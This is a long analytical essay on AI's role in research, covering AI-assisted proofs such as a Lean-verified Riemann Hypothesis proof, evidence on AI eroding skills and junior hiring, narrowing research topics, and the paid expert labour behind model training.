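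One of the most important was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Outside mathematicians could study it because OpenAI published a 199-page explanation, also written by AI. They found many familiar ideas in it. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford told Hindustan Times that people had toyed with many of them but may have lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put them together. The proof was what Boden calls combination, and it settled a question Keating had not expected to see settled in his lifetime.

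More results followed in theoretical computer science. The Romanian article *Un matematician celebru este uluit de descoperirile recente făcute cu AI* reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was astonished by recent discoveries made with AI. OpenAI claims to have found the exact limit on how efficiently a computer can multiply large matrices, a question almost six decades old. AI training consists mostly of matrix multiplication, but a theoretical limit of this kind is a poor guide to the speed of practical programs. OpenAI and Anthropic also separately presented proofs for VP versus VNP, a long-standing problem about how difficult certain calculations are.

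Nearly all these examples come from companies that sell AI and publish their successes. The public seldom learns how many problems the models failed to solve. Anthropic did report one failure, when it asked Claude during the summer to prove the Riemann Hypothesis and Claude instead produced a smaller new result about the same subject. According to Anthropic, two of its own mathematicians, including Alpöge, examined the result, and Claude and another employee turned it into a computer-checked proof.

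### How mathematicians checked the Riemann proof

The Riemann Hypothesis dates from 1859 and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the points at which a certain function, the zeta function, equals zero. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the hypothesis places all of them on a single line. If it is true, the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be. (The quasi-Riemann hypothesis only keeps the zeros a fixed distance away from the edge of the region where they could lie.)

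On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A small program called the kernel checks Lean code, accepting a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The kernel is ordinary software with fixed rules, so it does not share a language model's weaknesses.

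A correct Lean proof can prove the wrong statement, so the volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, compared Alpöge's statement with the library's definition of the Riemann Hypothesis. The two were identical, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology confirmed that all 175,187 files passed the check and that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms.

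The proof also passed several independently written checkers, which are unlikely to all contain the same mistake. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of these checkers have been formally proven unable to accept a false proof. One day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance.

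The result is therefore very probably correct, and expert forecasters had not expected it. Understanding AI reports that they had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the institute's problems by the end of the year, and that Tao had recently suggested 2050 as the year for an AI-assisted proof of this one.

### Who had the ideas

The checkers can show that the proof is correct but not whether Alpöge or Claude thought of it. Outsiders have to rely mainly on Alpöge's note for that. He had reason to emphasise Claude's part, since he works for Anthropic, which listed its shares in the same week, but he also had reason to emphasise his own.

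Alpöge started from a proof that Sergei Stepanov had published in 1969 for a similar statement in a simpler setting, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. In outline, Stepanov's method works like this:

1. To show that an equation has few solutions, construct a polynomial that equals zero at every solution.
2. Arrange for it to have a repeated zero at each one, just as (x − 2)³ is zero three times over at x = 2.
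3. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats. If each of N solutions is a zero m times over, N × m cannot exceed d, so N is at most d/m.

Calculus can show whether a zero is repeated, but it does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude replaced repeated zeros with a long chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. In a note reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge writes that he was combining two ideas from a simplified version of the problem, one of them already new, and that he guided the work to the right analogous case. Claude then proposed a chain of √X links for a sum over the numbers up to X, or 1,000 links for a sum up to one million.

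Alpöge says that many more such suggestions followed and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* adds that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that he warned his summary of them might make no sense. So Claude must have contributed more than routine calculation, but Alpöge chose the direction. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse" in a report that Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reproduces.

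It is not known whether Claude could have solved the problem without Alpöge's guidance. It had failed to do so a few months earlier, but Anthropic may have used a weaker model then. Testing the current model on the same problem without guidance would be informative only if its training data did not include the proof or any discussion of it.

### New concepts or powerful search

In March 2026 Tao said that mathematicians valued the Riemann Hypothesis partly because they were fairly sure that proving it would take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. A new connection would be combination in Boden's sense, while a new type of mathematics would come closer to changing the rules.

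Nobody knows yet whether the proof relies on new ideas or existing techniques. Keating's first impression was that it uses "completely different ingredients" from the quasi-Riemann proof. James Maynard, also at Oxford, thought it was too early to say how much of it is a conceptual breakthrough and how much uses existing techniques. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the proof, told Hindustan Times that mathematicians know it is correct but "don't know what the proof is".

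The length of the original proof made it seem more difficult than it was. On 25 November a team at Anthropic published a shorter version of about 76,000 lines, also produced with Claude. Deleting unused code had removed only about 8%, so most of the reduction came from reorganising the argument. Some parts needed entirely new arguments, ITHome reports. Claude wrote all the code, while people gave directions and suggestions.

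Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo is turning the proof into ordinary mathematical language with help from several AI models. His draft had reached 265 pages by 22 November but still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). (Alpöge had said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but later called this a joke.)

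A second attempt at a proof may show whether existing mathematics was enough to solve the problem. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an unfinished proof of over 900 pages that he had worked on for almost 12 years without AI. It takes a completely different approach, and Brian Conrad of Stanford University, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, considers it credible and without major gaps. Masullo says it is not ready for publication. If the proof holds up, at least one person working alone could solve the problem, so solving it does not prove superhuman creativity.

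Even a powerful search cannot find a long proof by trying every path. A proof with 50 steps and ten plausible options at each has 10⁵⁰ possible paths, far more than any computer could try. Lean can reject a wrong step but does not suggest the right one, so the model has to guess well which options are worth trying. Sceptics may still call Claude's contribution search, but this kind of guessing is a large part of what mathematicians mean by intuition.

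Whether mathematicians can use the ideas elsewhere will be a better test of conceptual novelty. Alpöge expects the method to extend to an even more general version of the hypothesis. The case for a new concept will be strong if others use the method on problems that he and Claude never considered, but if it works only here, the proof will look more like an extraordinary combination of known tools.

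### Subjects without a quick check

Bisht and colleagues are sceptical that AI systems can make discoveries on their own in the natural sciences. They do not dispute that AI systems can do so in mathematics, where a proof assistant finds an error within seconds. But to design a better battery material, a researcher may need hours to simulate each candidate and months to make it in a laboratory. The simulation measures stability only indirectly, and someone has to interpret the laboratory result.

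The table assumes that one idea in 1,000 works and that a system has to test all 1,000 one after another. The times for a single check are illustrative.

| Way of checking | Time for one check | Time for 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| Proof assistant | 10 seconds | 2.8 hours |
| Simulation of a material | 5 hours | 7 months |
| Making the material | 2 months | 167 years |

A hundred laboratories working in parallel would reduce the last figure to 20 months. A researcher with better judgement could do almost as well with a single laboratory: if one idea in 20 worked, 20 experiments would take a little over three years. Choosing ideas well matters more when checking them is slow, but so far models have shown they can choose well mainly in subjects where they could practise against a fast check.

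Models also lack some of the information needed for good judgement. Scientists mostly publish what worked, so training data seldom covers materials that laboratories tried and abandoned. Unpublished records can partly fill this gap. In 2016 Paul Raccuglia and colleagues trained a program on unpublished failed experiments, and it predicted the conditions for making new compounds better than experienced chemists did. But laboratories have to record their failures before anyone can train a model on them, and some practical knowledge, such as how to recognise a suspiciously clean measurement, is hard to record at all.

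In other cases, the available check would reward the wrong idea. Copernicus's theory that the planets circle the Sun made less accurate predictions than Ptolemy's older theory, in which everything circles the Earth, so a program that scored theories by their accuracy would have rated Ptolemy's higher. Copernicus assumed that the planets moved in perfect circles, and Kepler corrected this with ellipses more than half a century later. Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Terence Tao* uses this history to argue that science can take decades or longer to confirm a correct idea.

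Tao thinks that AI has made generating ideas almost effortless and that evaluating them is now the bottleneck (The Decoder, *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*). Si and colleagues' experiments support this view, since their experts needed more than 100 hours per idea to find out which proposals were good.

Physics fits the same pattern so far. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that a research system built on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a mathematical conjecture about quantum computing, dating from 2008, by its third day. By contrast, Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* notes that an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens without arriving at a realistic quantum theory of gravity. That one failure is weak evidence, since the problem has also defeated physicists for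 decades, but even a promising theory would need an experiment to confirm it.

AI research falls between mathematics and chemistry in how easily ideas can be tested. Researchers can test many ideas in small training runs that take hours, and a program can compute the loss. Pachocki thinks AI could bring a sudden wave of fundamental improvements to pretraining as early as 2027, because researchers have often missed simple ideas for years. He acknowledges, though, that the field depends more on experiments than mathematics does. Small runs also don't always predict the results of large ones. The transformer's advantage over the older design grew with scale, so a model that searches only with small experiments could overlook the next method whose advantage grows in this way.

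## Whether human expertise and research capacity are declining

Where no program can check an answer quickly, AI development still relies on people to choose promising ideas and judge results. Such people could become scarcer in three ways. Experts could lose a skill because AI does the work that kept them in practice, beginners could rely on AI so early that they never acquire the skill, or fewer people could enter a field. A hospital, for example, might notice within months that its experts were getting worse, but a shortage of newcomers could stay hidden for a decade while older staff were still working.

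Researchers have measured some of these declines directly and inferred others from short experiments or hiring figures, but a few are so far only feared.

### Experts who lose a skill

The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark suspicious spots on the screen. They compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

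The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the change and in 22.4% of 648 examinations after it. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

The study can't show that AI caused this. Nobody assigned doctors or centres to AI at random, and the patients or the season may have made a difference. The computer scientist Venet Osmani pointed out that the total number of examinations at the centres, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired. There were also only about 40 examinations per doctor in each period, too few to tell whether most doctors got worse or a few got much worse. The review found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skills in this way.

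Experiments can rule out some of these alternatives, but they cover much shorter periods. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave online participants a series of fraction problems. A randomly chosen group could use GPT-5, which already had the solutions, until the researchers removed it without warning for the last three problems. The AI group solved 57% of those three problems, compared with 74% for the control group.

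Much of that gap probably came from a design flaw. The researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could meet this threshold by copying answers. The researchers excluded only 6 of the 191 people in the AI group, compared with 43 of the 163 in the control group. In a second experiment, with 585 people in the final sample, they instead based exclusions on a test that everyone took without AI. The gap shrank to six points, 71% against 77%. The AI group also skipped slightly more problems, but this difference could have been due to chance.

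A six-point loss after about 15 minutes is still surprising. It may reflect a drop in effort more than a loss of skill, since people don't forget fractions that quickly. No experiment has tested whether such effects build up over years of daily use.

### Beginners who never acquire it

The evidence on learning is stronger because several teams have run randomised experiments. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers to learn Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks, and half could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o. All of them then took a quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and explaining the library's main concepts.

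In a study from an Anthropic research programme, participants who used AI averaged 50% on a quiz, while those without it averaged 67%, according to InfoQ (2026). The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, perhaps because people without AI had made more errors and had to fix them. The AI group was not significantly faster. Anthropic sells coding assistants, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

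The difference equals 0.74 standard deviations, but with 26 people in each group, the true effect could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it is weak evidence of what people would remember a month later. InfoQ describes the participants, who were new to this library, as mostly junior engineers, but more than half had at least seven years of programming experience.

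Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings to see how people used the chatbot, and sorted 24 of the 26 into six groups:

| Use of the chatbot | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
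| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 69%, about the same as those who worked without AI. The other 12 averaged 33%. The participants chose how to use AI, and the more curious or able ones may have chosen differently from the rest, so these averages are not enough to conclude that AI does no harm to people who ask for explanations.

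Comparing people by how they chose to use AI can be misleading, as Liu and colleagues' second experiment shows. Participants who said they had used the AI mainly to get answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. But people in the AI group who had not used it solved 89%, compared with 77% in the control group. Both groups had worked through the same problems unaided, so the 12-point difference must come from existing differences between the people in them or from chance.

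*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of delegation more directly by assigning 54 computer-science students to different kinds of AI. Each student built a small game as a web page. Some used an agent that edited their code, while the others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write the program themselves. The agent's users produced more accurate programs more quickly, but they then scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code.

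Afterwards, everyone had to add features to their program without the agent. Those who had used it did slightly better, but only because they started from better programs. When the researchers adjusted for this, the agent's users did worse. Beginners with the agent also handed in programs as accurate as those of more skilled students, but understood them less well. An employer who judges junior staff by their output could therefore overlook a loss of skill for some time.

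*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes the largest of the classroom trials, by Bastani and colleagues. About 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a version that gave hints instead of solutions, or without AI. The ordinary chatbot raised scores during practice by 48%, but its users then scored 17% lower than the control group in an exam without AI. The hint-giving version raised practice scores by 127%, and its users did about as well as the control group in the exam.

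This suggests that withholding the answer protects learning, but the researchers had also given the hint-giving chatbot the correct solutions and advice from teachers, while the ordinary one often got the problems wrong. Some of the harm may therefore have come from bad explanations, which would be rarer with today's models. Bad explanations cannot account for all the harm in such studies, though, because the AI that Liu and colleagues used was accurate.

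### When AI helps people learn

In other experiments, people learned more with AI. Fan describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people studied with or without an AI assistant and then took a supervised test without one. The AI group scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average student from the 50th to about the 61st percentile. Most of the gain remained a week later. In a trial with 968 people by Kumar and colleagues, participants practised responding with empathy themselves and used AI only for feedback on their attempts. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations.

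AI may also help train doctors. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who first trained with AI had better results in later colonoscopies. The study compared only six doctors, using past records, so one talented trainee could account for much of the difference. At most, it suggests that the same kind of software could help beginners while making experts less attentive.

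The trials suggest that AI harms learning when it does the part of the task the learner needs to practise, and can improve learning when it explains or corrects. But researchers have mostly tested this over minutes or weeks. In a longer study by Barcaui, also described by Fan, 120 students took a surprise test 45 days after studying. Those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had not.

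Nobody has measured the effect across a whole generation of students or workers. AI companies can see millions of conversations but not what their users can do without AI. Experiments can test this, but they rarely include more than 1,000 people. Fan therefore claims only that current data are not enough to tell whether AI is eroding skills on a large scale.

The nearest thing to large-scale evidence is an analysis by Rismanchian and colleagues of 3.2 million interactions on an online learning platform. They found that, after ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems that chatbots can solve. Students' results fell on supervised tests of what they remembered and rose on unsupervised ones. The study was observational, and other things changed in those years. But a general decline in schooling would not explain why the unsupervised results rose, while chatbot use would explain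 both changes.

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner et al., 2026) surveyed people at a German university three times over six months. The share of participants who used AI daily rose from 52% to 96%. The study also reports that accuracy fell from 95% on the easiest of four kinds of problem to 48% on the hardest. Any group would do worse on harder problems, so this drop is not evidence that participants' ability declined.

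The more useful finding is that participants were overconfident. On the hardest problem, their confidence in their answers exceeded their accuracy by about 35 percentage points. They reported this confidence themselves, and the researchers never tested whether they could spot an error. The study cannot show that AI made anyone worse at solving or checking problems, because it had no control group, its three rounds had only 21, 36 and 23 participants, and some people joined or left between rounds.

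Many professionals already believe that AI is weakening their skills. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), a survey of software practitioners, 64% named skill degradation as a challenge and 74% named over-dependence on AI. These are opinions, and people can overestimate or underestimate their own abilities. In the study's interviews, 19 of 20 practitioners said they made sure they understood unfamiliar work before handing it to AI, a habit that the experiments associate with better learning.

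Some researchers have similar fears about their own profession. Salatino, Scherp and colleagues (2026) worry in *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?* that young scholars will learn to select AI output without being able to question it. They say they deliberately exaggerate the risks, and they did not report measuring researchers' skills. The experiments with programmers make the fear plausible, but nobody has yet compared scientists who trained with AI with those who trained without it.

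### Fewer first jobs

Someone who never gets a first job loses far more practice than someone who relies too much on a chatbot. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford report a 19% employment gap among young Americans in AI-exposed jobs, based on records from ADP, which runs payroll for many US employers. In their August 2026 update, they find no widespread displacement of workers overall.

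The 19% is a relative figure, so some of the gap can come from growth in less exposed jobs, such as those in health care. If the number of young people in less exposed jobs had grown by 10%, for example, a 19% gap would mean that the number in exposed jobs had fallen by about 11% (1.10 × 0.81 = 0.89).

The payroll records measure the gap, but AI's role in it is an inference, and several other causes are possible. Interest rates rose steeply from 2022, as technology companies were discovering that they had hired too many people during the pandemic. A US tax change that took effect that year also made software development more expensive by requiring companies to spread their deductions for it over five years. ChatGPT was released that November, so AI and these other causes would have begun to affect hiring at about the same time.

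To separate the effect of AI from that of interest rates, the Stanford team compared young people at the same employer in jobs more and less exposed to AI. If higher interest rates made a company cut all hiring equally, this comparison would show no gap. But higher rates could still produce a gap if the company cancelled new software projects first and kept hiring elsewhere.

Later events are evidence against both explanations. US interest rates fell in 2024 and 2025, and in July 2025 Congress restored the immediate deduction for software developed in the United States. If these had been the main causes, the gap should have begun to close. Instead, it went from 13% in the team's first report, in August 2025, to 19%, although the two figures may not be strictly comparable. AI therefore probably accounts for at least part of the gap. Employers may also be hiring fewer people because they expect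 AI to do the work soon, and they could quickly hire more if they turned out to be wrong.

Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger also found that junior employment fell at US companies that had begun to use generative AI, compared with those that had not, mainly because the adopters hired fewer people. Companies that adopt AI early may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard's Danish study, which found no effect on earnings or hours, linked surveys of chatbot use to official records and had enough data to rule out an average effect of more than about 1%. That average covers workers of all ages, so it could hide a loss among newcomers, but the result makes a general collapse in demand for workers exposed to AI unlikely.

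Even if AI caused the whole gap, that would not mean 19% of future experts are missing. The exposed jobs include customer service as well as programming, and few AI researchers start their careers in customer service. Some of the people affected will find their first job later or learn their profession elsewhere. Fan cites economic models in which automating entry-level tasks removes the work that gives juniors tacit knowledge, which is know-how that experts cannot fully write down. Those models explain how a shortage of experts could arise, but nobody has yet observed a shortage that began this way.

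### Where AI researchers work and who trains them

AI research itself has attracted more people. Stanford's AI Index counted about 102,000 AI publications in 2013 and 242,000 in 2023. Salatino and colleagues report that ICML, one of the field's main conferences, had received 33,540 abstracts by the deadline for its 2026 meeting. These numbers overstate the growth in research, because some of the abstracts presumably never became full papers and AI tools make papers easier to write. Even so, the field is unlikely to be running out of people.

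The bigger change is that more researchers now work for companies. In *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023), Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported that about 70% of new North American doctorates in AI went to companies in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. They also reported that companies' share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. The shift is a measurable loss for universities, but it may have sped up AI progress, since companies can give researchers far more computing power.

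Losing professors to companies may harm research later, because professors also train the next generation of researchers. Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin studied AI professors who left North American universities for companies, and found that students at the affected universities later founded fewer AI start-ups. This is evidence that the departures hurt students' education, although founding a company is an indirect measure of research skill. Companies also train people on the job, but they publish less of what they know. For example, OpenAI kept its pretraining losses secret for years.

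Public funding has been under pressure too, above all in the United States. The White House proposed cutting the 2026 budget of the National Science Foundation, the country's main public funder of academic computer science, by more than half, but Congress cut it only slightly. The foundation awarded about 1,500 graduate research fellowships in 2025, down from about 2,000 the year before.

Foreign students matter even more to the supply of researchers, because they earn more than half of US doctorates in computer science. In autumn 2025, a survey by the Institute of International Education found 12% fewer international graduate students at US universities than a year earlier. That figure covers all subjects and includes a large share of master's students, so the drop among future AI researchers could be much smaller. A doctorate takes five or six years, so even a real drop would hardly affect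 the number of new researchers before 2030. Some of these students will train in other countries instead, where they can still contribute to AI.

Data show a fall in some of the places and grants for future researchers in the United States, but a shortage of AI researchers has so far only been inferred. The number of researchers could also keep growing while their work becomes less varied.

### Whether research topics are narrowing

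Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, argue that this is happening. They took the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract of 7.2 million computer-science papers published from 1990 to 2025, and used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly researchers' attention was spread over them. The coefficient is 0 if every keyword is equally common and approaches 1 if a few keywords account for nearly all uses.

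The coefficient barely moved for 27 years, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in the eight years after 2017, when the transformer appeared. If half of the keywords were common and half were rare, with equal frequencies within each half, that rise would mean the common half's share of all mentions grew from 76% to 83%. This is a clear narrowing, but it leaves plenty of work on other topics.

Some of the rise could come from a change in vocabulary. Researchers who once had separate terms for their methods may now all write "transformer" while doing different things with it. Language models that help write abstracts could also make the wording more uniform, but they became popular only in late 2022, so they can't explain a rise that began five years earlier.

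Researchers have changed areas as well as keywords. Over the same 36 years, Lu and colleagues counted 918,862 occasions on which an author's main area changed between AI, computer systems and theory, and 54% of these moves were into AI. The other 46% may nearly all have been out of AI, so the net gain for AI could be as small as about 70,000 moves. Many of the other moves may come from people whose work spans two areas and whose label changes with each year's papers.

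AI's share of computer-science papers rose from 40% in 2017 to over 55% in 2025, while the shares of systems and theory fell. A smaller share doesn't necessarily mean fewer papers. If the total number of papers grew by more than a third over that period, the rest of computer science published more in 2025 than in 2017. A drop in the amount of systems research would matter for AI, because systems researchers work out how to train one model on many thousands of chips.

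#### Whether each breakthrough uses up ideas

The study's most ambitious claim is that breakthroughs exhaust the supply of ideas from which the next one could come. To test it, the researchers treat every noun in titles and abstracts as an idea:

1. A noun counts as established in a year if it appears in at least ten papers that year and at least ten the next.
2. It is a new idea the first time this happens.
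3. It is dead after three years in a row without being established, though it can come back later.
4. The ideas that are alive in a given year make up the field's active stock.

The stock grew after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition model that started the current era of AI, and again after the transformer. Each time it rose toward a higher ceiling than before and then fell, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the transformer. After large language models arrived in 2022, the stock began to fall before reaching its new ceiling. The researchers found similar cycles in structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other molecules.

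Nouns are a crude proxy for ideas. Researchers have invented many kinds of attention, but "attention" is still one noun, and a word can disappear because people now take the idea for granted. The most recent fall is also the least certain. The researchers took their data from a catalogue as it stood in December 2025, and a noun counts for 2024 only if the catalogue already included enough papers from 2025. Delays in adding papers could therefore make the latest ideas look rarer than they are. Lu and colleagues consider the period since 2022 too short for a definite conclusion.

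The pattern also doesn't show that the field is running out of breakthroughs. AlexNet, the transformer and ChatGPT came about five years apart, with no sign of the gaps getting longer. The study also found that AI gains more new ideas and loses fewer than the rest of computer science. The danger it describes is mainly to research outside the currently dominant approach. For decades, most AI researchers had given up on neural networks, and the next important method may be similarly neglected today. If everyone who might develop it has moved to language models, it could arrive much later without anyone noticing the delay.

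#### Whether reviewers can still judge the work

The same study found that reviewers have become less sure of their judgements. Between 2017 and 2025, their average confidence fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a scale from 0 to 5, across 73,089 reviews of conference papers. This may mean that the field has grown faster than its supply of experienced reviewers, or that more papers now use AI methods that reviewers do not know well.

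The figures for the earliest and latest years, however, come from very few conferences. Of the dated conferences listed, only ICLR has editions from before 2021, and only ICLR and AAAI have one from 2025. Most of the others are from 2023 or 2024, so the mix of conferences changed over the period. The researchers adjusted the scores for each conference's own scale, but reviewers in different communities may also differ in how readily they admit doubt. Reviewers who feel less confident also do not necessarily judge papers less well.

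Several conferences now respond to the large number of submissions by requiring authors who submit more papers to review more. Lu and colleagues tested this rule in a simulation of 100 scientists, five of whom wrote far more papers than the rest. Those five did much of the reviewing, and accepted papers clustered around their tastes. The researchers chose the simulation's settings by hand and offer it only as an illustration of how such a rule could narrow a field.

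The University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise* also reports that fields and scientists that adopt AI tools tend to cover a smaller range of knowledge. James Evans worked on both projects, so the findings are not fully independent. The association also does not show that AI caused the narrowing, since scientists may adopt AI mostly for questions that already have plenty of data.

#### Whether growth makes up for it

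More researchers can compensate for ideas becoming harder to find, up to a point. Lu and colleagues cite an estimate that research productivity across the economy halves about every 13 years, which means research effort has to grow by about 5.5% a year to keep progress steady. The AI Index's publication counts grew by about 9% a year between 2013 and 2023. That would have been more than enough if each paper had represented the same amount of work and research productivity in AI had fallen at the economy-wide rate.

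The comparison depends on how much the additional papers differ from the existing ones. Ten teams that test the same small change to a transformer add ten papers to the count but may produce only one finding. Growth in the number of papers would then overstate the growth in useful research. The narrowing of topics since 2017 suggests that this has happened to some extent, though nobody has measured how much.

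## How a loss of experts could hold back AI

A shortage of experts would slow AI only in work where developers still depend on them, such as law, medicine or management. If fewer people learned one of these professions, developers would have fewer experts to set hard problems and recognise good answers. Their models would then train on easier tasks and less reliable grades, and might stop improving at that profession's work while still getting better at programming.

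### What experts supply

Suppose a developer wants to train a model to review contracts. It needs lawyers for several jobs:

1. They review some contracts themselves and write out full solutions for the model to imitate.
2. They design new tasks that are hard enough for the model to fail some of them.
3. They write a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached, such as three points for noticing that a limit on liability doesn't cover data breaches.
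4. They read the model's answers and look for mistakes that the rubric missed.
5. They decide what a good review should achieve. One client may want to hear about every conceivable risk, while another mainly wants to sign by Friday.

According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, contractors for online platforms do much of this work. They include laid-off professionals and recent graduates with advanced degrees who face a very poor job market. In the short run, then, a weak job market gives AI developers more experts to choose from.

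Choosing goals is the hardest job to hand over to AI. Bisht and colleagues give the example of MatterGen, a system that can propose new materials with almost any property a scientist specifies. For a solid-state battery, conductivity is easy to specify, but the real obstacle may be whether a factory can make the material. Someone who knows the field has to decide which problem to work on.

### How much expert work developers buy

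Nobody has good statistics on this spending. *Feeding the machine*, a press feature from December 2025, cites rough estimates from investors and industry insiders that about five companies accounted for most of the over $10 billion spent that year. For comparison, the four biggest technology companies expect to invest $720–740 billion in 2026.

The best-documented supplier is Mercor, which recruits experts for AI developers. Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that Mercor's annualised revenue rose from $760 million at the end of 2025 to $3 billion at the end of October 2026. About 91% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build foundation models, and it passes on roughly two-thirds to its contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026).

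Human work used to train AI can be very expensive. Recruiters advertise $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). In China, a complete record of one complicated office task done across several programs can sell for about 10,000 yuan ($1,500), according to 虎嗅网's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026).

Yet the work involves relatively few people. At its October rate, Mercor would pay contractors about $2 billion a year. If they earned $100 an hour on average, that would pay for 20 million hours, the full-time work of about 10,000 people. The United States alone has about 1.3 million lawyers. Even if the whole industry needed ten times as many experts as Mercor, developers could probably still outbid other employers long after hospitals and law firms began to notice a shortage. They would have more trouble hiring in a speciality that only a few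 dozen people understand.

Paying for expert judgement also doesn't guarantee getting it. 虎嗅网 describes Chinese data orders worth 5 million yuan that pass through several subcontractors, until the price per item is only 1.5 to 3 yuan. Some sellers do the first 5% of an order carefully and pad out the rest. Large buyers have responded by training models with and without each supplier's data and blacklisting suppliers whose data doesn't help. But this works only if the buyer can test the model reliably, and 虎嗅网 reports that some data companies also sell material for inflating benchmark scores.

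### Al-Dahle's argument

In a May 2026 essay for VentureBeat, Al-Dahle considers what happens once today's experts retire. He expects developers to keep needing human evaluators because knowledge work, unlike the game of Go, has no fixed rules or clear results. But companies are automating document review, first-pass research and code checking, the simpler work in which future evaluators develop their judgment.

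He notes that past societies lost skills such as making Roman concrete through plague, conquest or the collapse of institutions. He argues that a field could now lose its expertise because thousands of employers each made a sensible decision. A law firm that stops training juniors saves money immediately and can hope to hire senior lawyers trained elsewhere later, but this fails if every firm stops training them.

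Al-Dahle sets too strict a condition for AI systems to teach themselves. A model doesn't need permanent rules if developers can retrain it faster than the rules change. It also doesn't need a score that perfectly measures the whole job. For instance, a program can check whether a legal memo cites real cases, even if only a lawyer can judge its strategy. Such partial checks leave people with less work, though it is the hardest part.

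He cites a halving of new-graduate hiring at major technology companies since 2019 as evidence that junior jobs are disappearing. Higher interest rates and other causes probably explain part of that fall. His claim that the industry neglects the supply of future evaluators is better supported. Developers spend billions on existing experts' time, but almost none of that money goes to training new ones. High pay may still attract people to a profession if there are junior jobs in which they can learn it.

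One of his examples is advanced mathematics, which he fears will shrink once organisations no longer need mathematicians. That would be a great loss to human understanding, but AI progress would probably suffer less there than in most fields, because software can check proofs without mathematicians.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

A related argument is that models can't replace experts because text leaves out their tacit knowledge, a concept that goes back to the philosopher Michael Polanyi in the 1960s. Bisht and colleagues apply this argument to research on solid battery materials. Experienced chemists know which published recipes tend to leave unwanted by-products and which conductivity readings merely reflect the shape of the sample.

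The lack of published failures may also keep models from learning when to give up on an idea. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ding and Li in which language models did simulated research. The models could extend known results step by step but consistently missed anomalies that should have made them drop a hypothesis.

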